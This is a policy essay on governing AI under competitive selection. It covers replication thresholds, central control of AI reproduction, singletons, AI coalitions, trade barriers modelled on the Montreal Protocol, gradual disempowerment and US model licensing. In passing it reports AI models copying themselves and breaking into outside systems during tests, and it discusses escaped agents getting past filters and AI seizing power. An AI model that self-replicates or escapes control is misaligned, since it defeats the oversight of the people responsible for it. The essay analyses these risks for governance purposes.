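In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania proposes limits on replication modelled on $R_0$, the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population without immunity. If each unauthorised copy of an agent produced 0.8 further copies on average, an escape would die out after about five copies in total. At 1.2, it could grow without limit. Ulrich also suggests graded safety levels for software, like those for biological laboratories, a public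 register of weaknesses in self-modifying code, and supervised trials whose rules are adjusted with experience.

The average number of successors per copy can mislead when copies vary. Suppose 99 of 100 escaped copies belong to a variant that averages 0.8 successors per copy, and the other belongs to a variant that averages 1.1. The overall average is about 0.8, well below the limit, but the second variant can keep growing after the first has died out. A useful limit would have to apply to the fastest-growing variant a tester can find, with a margin for faster ones that appear later.

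An evolvability assessment would also do nothing about model B, which does not copy itself, acquire computing power or rewrite its own code. People buy B because it looks reliable, and it could take over the market while meeting every condition on Rana and Singh's list. The assessment addresses AI that might go feral, so other rules would have to address ordinary commercial selection.

### Central control of reproduction

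Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, propose restricting replication, treating variants of models as genetic material, and reshaping selection pressures to disfavour deception and loss of control. The Hungarian centre's account goes further on replication, stating that central human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

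Complete control would stop feral evolution by definition, but control is hard to make complete when there are many copies. If each of a million authorised copies has a one in a million chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. An equally reliable second safeguard that fails independently of the first would reduce that chance to about one in a million. Engineers of modified bacteria also combine independent safeguards. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that building several separate dependencies into essential genes can reduce escapes below detectable levels, though predictions of the escape rate still rest on strong assumptions.

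Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. A bacterium that loses one dependency by mutation is no closer to losing the next, but an agent skilled enough to get past a network filter may use the same skill to forge a signature. The second safeguard could therefore add much less protection than the multiplication implies.

Still, controls don't have to be perfect to prevent this danger. Escaped copies can evolve only if they keep running, make at least one successor each on average, and pass on differences that affect how well their successors do. Authorities can interfere with all three. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, correctly point out that models have already copied themselves in tests, including by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but a copy that loses its server within a day, before copying itself,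 has no descendants.

Central control also solves less of the problem than its supporters might hope. A central authority would be another selector, and it could select harmful traits even with full control. The egg producers controlled every mating and still bred hens that killed each other. If the authority relied on a single flawed test, every approved model would have passed it, whereas separate regulators might make different mistakes. Boudry and Friederich count AI-driven concentration of power among the technology's risks, and an office that licensed every copy of every model would itself hold considerable power.

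Once an open-weight model is public, nobody can recall it from every disk that holds it. Institutions have a better chance of control where reproduction needs something scarce. Boudry and Friederich observe that efforts to limit nuclear weapons concentrate on a few critical steps, such as enriching uranium. Training a leading AI model has a comparable bottleneck because it needs so much computing power. Copying the finished model takes only storage and a connection, but running a great many copies takes data centres. Cloud companies that refused to run unsigned or revoked agents could not prevent a theft, but they could keep the thief from running a million copies of the stolen model. But a company that ran such agents anyway would get the business that the others had turned away.

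## Whether institutions can hold out against competition

A law that binds every cloud company in a country stops them from undercutting each other, but customers may then rent computers abroad. Governments can respond with a treaty, but countries outside it can undercut its members. At each level, whoever restrains selection among AI systems competes with others who don't, so selection may act against restraint itself. This problem ends only if the rules cover everyone or restraint stops being a disadvantage.

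Restraint can last longer at the level of countries. Only a few countries have leading AI developers, countries seldom disappear, and they copy each other's laws. In such a small population, luck can outweigh a modest advantage, as it did among the five frontier model lines. Selection among countries is also slow. If two countries started with equal economies and strict AI rules cut one's annual growth by one percentage point, its economy would take about 70 years to fall to half the size of its unrestrained competitor's. If the rules cut growth by 20 points, it would take less than four years. How long a country can hold out therefore depends on how much growth or military strength it gives up.

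### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything people care about. He described two ways this could happen. In one, people who have moved their minds onto computers gradually replace parts of them with more efficient standard modules, until the economy is productive but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but lose humour, love, art and play, because these no longer help them compete.

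Even a small disadvantage is enough for his argument. Suppose two groups earn the same return on their wealth, but one spends 2% of its wealth each year on art and friendship while the other reinvests everything. Even if the first group starts with 99% of the total wealth, the second will own half in about 230 years.

Bostrom's remedy is to change what makes agents fit, for example by taxing those that only grow and subsidising those that do something worthwhile. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so he concluded that only a singleton could reliably steer evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad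 or neutral, and favours a good one because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not.

The conclusion holds only if the things people value are a competitive handicap. If candid AI models win more customers than deceptive ones, nobody needs a world government to protect candour. Selection would also continue inside a singleton. Officials would compete for promotion and AI advisers for influence, and the ones who rose might be those best at pleasing whoever was in charge.

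A singleton could also make a grave mistake about AI. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and each of ten independent countries has the same chance. If a mistake harms only the country that makes it, at least one of the ten will almost certainly escape, whereas the singleton's mistake would harm everyone. But if any country's mistake would harm the whole world, the ten countries have a 65% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 10% for the singleton. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest for dangers that spread across borders, such as feral AI, and much weaker for questions like how sycophantic a chatbot may be.

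### World government, agreements and defence

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers whether anything short of a singleton could hold out against competition. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should farm.

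Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors.

Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, which was practical because a fisher could see if somebody else was already in his spot when he arrived.

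Countries bargaining over AI would find it harder to see who was cheating, and no court could enforce a judgment against them. Assadi discusses proposals that might help, such as making each country deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement, or jointly building machines that enforce a treaty automatically. But a country could sabotage such a machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that secretly cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes.

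Assadi gives the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands as an example of defensive advantage. They kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. For AI, defence would solve only part of the problem. A country that nobody could invade or outbid could keep its strict rules, but it could not stop a careless country from releasing an AI that spread through everybody's computers.

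Assadi combines the three into a lower bound. Let $g$ be the chance of a world government, $c$ the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and $d$ the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge (1-g)(1-c)(1-d)$$

Someone who gives each a 50% chance gets a lower bound of 12.5%. They would have to give each about a 79% chance to bring the bound below 1%. The bound is conditional on humanity surviving and AI not seizing power first.

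The formula assumes that competition must win if all three are missing, and the bound depends mostly on this assumption. Assadi acknowledges that countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. One explanation is that technology has recently changed too fast for selection among institutions to finish. If progress eventually stalled, the same practices would stay advantageous for centuries and selection would catch up. This explanation is a reason to take the bound seriously over the very long run, but we can infer little from it about the next twenty years.

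The remedies also have drawbacks. A world government could become a global tyranny, and Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that such a state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Without competitors, its performance might also decay slowly, as often happens with old firms and legal systems. Assadi thinks that promoting agreements among countries may be more promising than promoting a world government. He adds that if competition really determines history, deliberate attempts to prevent an evolutionary future may not achieve much.

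### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes an AI Leviathan, in which many AIs with different goals would cooperate, with human help, to stop any one of them from seizing power. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans avoided the domination by the strongest male that is common among other primates because weaker individuals banded together against him. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical basis for this early because security is hard to add later, as it has been with the internet.

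A coalition of AIs can restrain its members only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. If one AI has 40% of the total power and the rest share 60%, the rest can restrain it. But if its power grows by 20% a round while theirs stays the same, it will be stronger than all the others combined after three rounds. So the coalition would have to act on a member's growth before that member had done anything wrong.

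A coalition strong enough to defeat any rogue AI could also turn on people. Hendrycks therefore wants AIs to depend on humans, for example by designing them so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well. He compares this to corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90% of the organic material the algae make. He thinks such dependence could help in the short term, until relations between humans and AI settle, but warns that evolution may eventually remove it, because an AI that doesn't need people can spread more easily than one that does. The coalition thus has the same weakness as a treaty among countries, because its members are also under selection and those that drop a restrictive rule gain an advantage over the rest.

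### A strict and a lax jurisdiction

A government's power over its own market may offer a less drastic solution. Suppose the world has two jurisdictions, one strict and one lax, each using 100 AI systems. In both, half the systems initially come from strict developers and half from lax ones. The strict developers' growth factor is 1.0 and the lax developers' is 1.2, as with models A and B. If customers can buy from anyone, lax developers' systems make up 86% of the total after ten rounds.

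If the strict jurisdiction bars lax systems from its market, lax developers can still take 86% of the lax jurisdiction's market, but none of the strict one's.

| Situation | Lax share of all systems after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Both markets open to everyone | 86% |
| Strict side bars lax systems, and the markets stay equal in size | 43% |
| Strict side bars lax systems, but the lax market grows by 20% a round | 74% |

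The last row shows the limit of a trade barrier, which stops lax developers from taking customers in the strict jurisdiction but doesn't help if loosely regulated AI makes the other side's whole economy, or its army, grow faster.

A barrier can also change what lax developers make. Suppose a developer can sell only one version of its product. The lax version earns 20% more wherever it is legal, but the compliant version can be sold everywhere. If the strict market is a share $m$ of the world, staying lax earns $1.2(1-m)$ and complying earns 1, so complying is more profitable once $m$ exceeds one sixth, which is roughly the EU's share of the world economy. If the lax version earns only 5% more, the threshold falls to about 5%. But if the developer can cheaply make two versions, it will comply in the strict market and stay lax elsewhere, however large the strict market is.

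### Races to the bottom and to the top

Governments do undercut each other in some areas, including corporate tax. The Tax Foundation found that the average rate fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from much of it. An important enough country can weaken a joint rule by refusing to follow it.

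In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how standards can rise instead of fall. American law lets California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards towards California's. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to use California's newer limits. But this "California effect" depended on federal permission, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions withdrawing approval for California's latest standards.

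The legal scholar Anu Bradford found a similar pattern in the EU, with its 450 million consumers, and called it the Brussels effect. In her account, the effect requires a large market, a regulator with the skill and will to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot move away, and companies that find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than to make several. Apple put a USB-C port on iPhones worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU requirement, because making a separate European phone would have been inconvenient. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it at first allowed them only in the EU.

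Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a European rule about how developers train models could affect users everywhere. Filters and instructions added after training are cheap to vary by country, so rules that developers can satisfy with a filter will probably have only local effects.

Companies can escape a tax more easily than an emissions standard. A company can move its profits to Ireland and still sell to Germans, but it can't sell a car in California that fails California's test. This is why Vogel found upward pressure mainly on standards for products, and less on standards for how companies make them. That is a problem for AI, because some of the danger arises before a model is on sale. Agents have broken into outside systems during developers' tests, for example, and a country that only checks imported models has no influence over a foreign laboratory's experiments.

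### The Montreal Protocol

Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, as a case of countries coordinating without a world government. The 1987 Montreal Protocol had to deal with the regress, because a country that stayed out could have taken over production from those that joined.

To make sure the members' market was large, the drafters had the protocol take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in the early 1990s paid for them to switch to other chemicals.

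In the toy case, a 20% advantage no longer makes up for being shut out of a strict market once that market exceeds one sixth of the world, and the Montreal Protocol's market started at two thirds. Each new member also made it more costly to stay out, which turned the outsider's usual advantage into a disadvantage. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

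Some producers did cheat. In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect and trace the increase because CFCs drift into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them without the producer's permission.

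AI is harder to control through trade rules than CFCs were. A training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and customs officers cannot stop a file. The chemical industry was also developing substitutes for CFCs, which some large producers expected to sell at a profit, whereas nobody has a harmless substitute for a more capable AI. The protocol shows that trade rules can end a regress when members control most of the market and can detect violations. For AI, the closest equivalent to a shipment of CFCs is probably a shipment of advanced chips, which are physical objects made by very few companies.

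### Institutions that no longer need people

Competition among institutions may wear down the rules that protect people, but *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a deeper problem. States, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI ever disobeys. If people lost influence in one area, they would be more likely to lose it in others, because economic power affects politics and culture, and the loss could be irreversible.

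Suppose a state collects 80 of every 100 units of revenue from people's work. It spends 10 units on schools and clinics, which raises the revenue from work by 20%, or 16 units, for a net gain of 6. If work by people later brings in only 20 units, the same spending raises revenue by only 4, a net loss of 6. Competition between states, which had selected for spending on schools and clinics, then selects against it.

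This complicates Hendrycks's advice that companies and countries should cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures", because some of those pressures have protected people. A government that had to compete for skilled workers had a reason to treat them well. A singleton would have no competitors, and if it also needed no workers, it would lack that reason.

Oil states are a partial test because they can fund themselves without relying much on taxes from people's work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth is associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that oil does not generally cause authoritarian rule. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that institutions built while a state needs its people can survive for decades after that need declines. The test is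 only partial because oil states still need soldiers and officials, which an AI-run state might not.

People could live on investments or taxes on AI, and keep their influence as owners and voters. They would depend on the state to keep enforcing their claims to that income. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but they would not have that fallback if their work were worthless.

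*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that such outcomes are likely without AI that pursues its own goals, and guesses that they are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among people. It adds that handing decisions to AI that really shares human aims could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to treating every delegation as a loss, but it leaves open whose aims the AI would share. For example, an AI could faithfully serve a ministry without helping the public.

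Competition may also undermine a technical solution. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls all the known remedies horrible, but a commenter replied that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigible AI would keep somebody in control, but if competition rewards the companies and officials who correct their AI least often, they may rarely use that control.

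*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes how people could give up control without any AI seeking it. Developers protect their models, improve them and acquire resources for them for business reasons, and in the process hand over more and more decisions. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Estep doubts that natural selection explains much of this, since AI lacks large populations of variants and regular generations, and proposes that humans merge with AI as a hedge against becoming irrelevant. Merging would not end the competitive pressure, because people who merged more completely might outcompete those who merged less, and the human part would survive only if it was worth the resources it used.

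The sociological objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organised against technologies they feared, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off major conflict before such AI arrives. That makes a smooth decline less likely. But opponents have often relied on strikes, boycotts and refusing to fight, which work only against institutions that need workers, customers and soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have more leverage now than they will have later, so waiting to deal with problems as they emerge could make them harder to fix.

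### American licensing and the race with China

The United States is a test of how much restraint a leading country will accept while it fears a competitor. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

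So a government can quickly restrain its own leading companies, even in the middle of a race, but it is less certain to keep doing so. In *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026), Reuters reported that President Trump did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". To a head of government facing this regress, restraint is acceptable until it reduces the country's lead too much.

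Closed models have a short lead over open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

A rule's effect on that lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows development. If every American model waited 30 days for a government review while its developers kept working on the next one, the lead in released models would fall from three months to two and stay there. If a rule instead made ten months of progress take eleven, the lead would shrink a little every month and vanish in less than three years. In a race, American officials could therefore sustain a review before release much more easily than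 a rule that slows research, because the review wouldn't shrink the lead further each year.

But a short lead also limits what licensing can achieve. If the government holds back a closed model because of a dangerous ability, an open-weight model with similar ability may appear about three months later, and no American official can recall it. The gap may be longer for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That is enough time to repair a good deal of vulnerable software, but licensing only postpones the harm unless the government and the developer tell the software's maintainers what to fix.

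An informal licence also concentrates power in a few officials. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. When the standard is secret, a company cannot tell whether it failed a safety test or fell out of favour, and other countries cannot adopt the rule even if it works.

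A trade barrier like the Montreal Protocol's would only partly work for AI. The United States could forbid its cloud companies and large businesses to use uninspected foreign models, and most would obey, but it could not stop individuals from downloading them. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots to register with its internet regulator, though partly to control what they say about politics. Jedlička notes that both states support AI for military as well as commercial purposes, and a barrier against imports would not slow a foreign military's use of AI.

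An agreement between the United States and China would need far fewer signatures than the Montreal Protocol did, because the two countries have nearly all the leading developers, but it would need much better verification. If American developers stopped for three months and Chinese developers secretly continued, the United States would lose its lead before it could prove the violation. Each side would therefore want a way to check the other's data centres before stopping.
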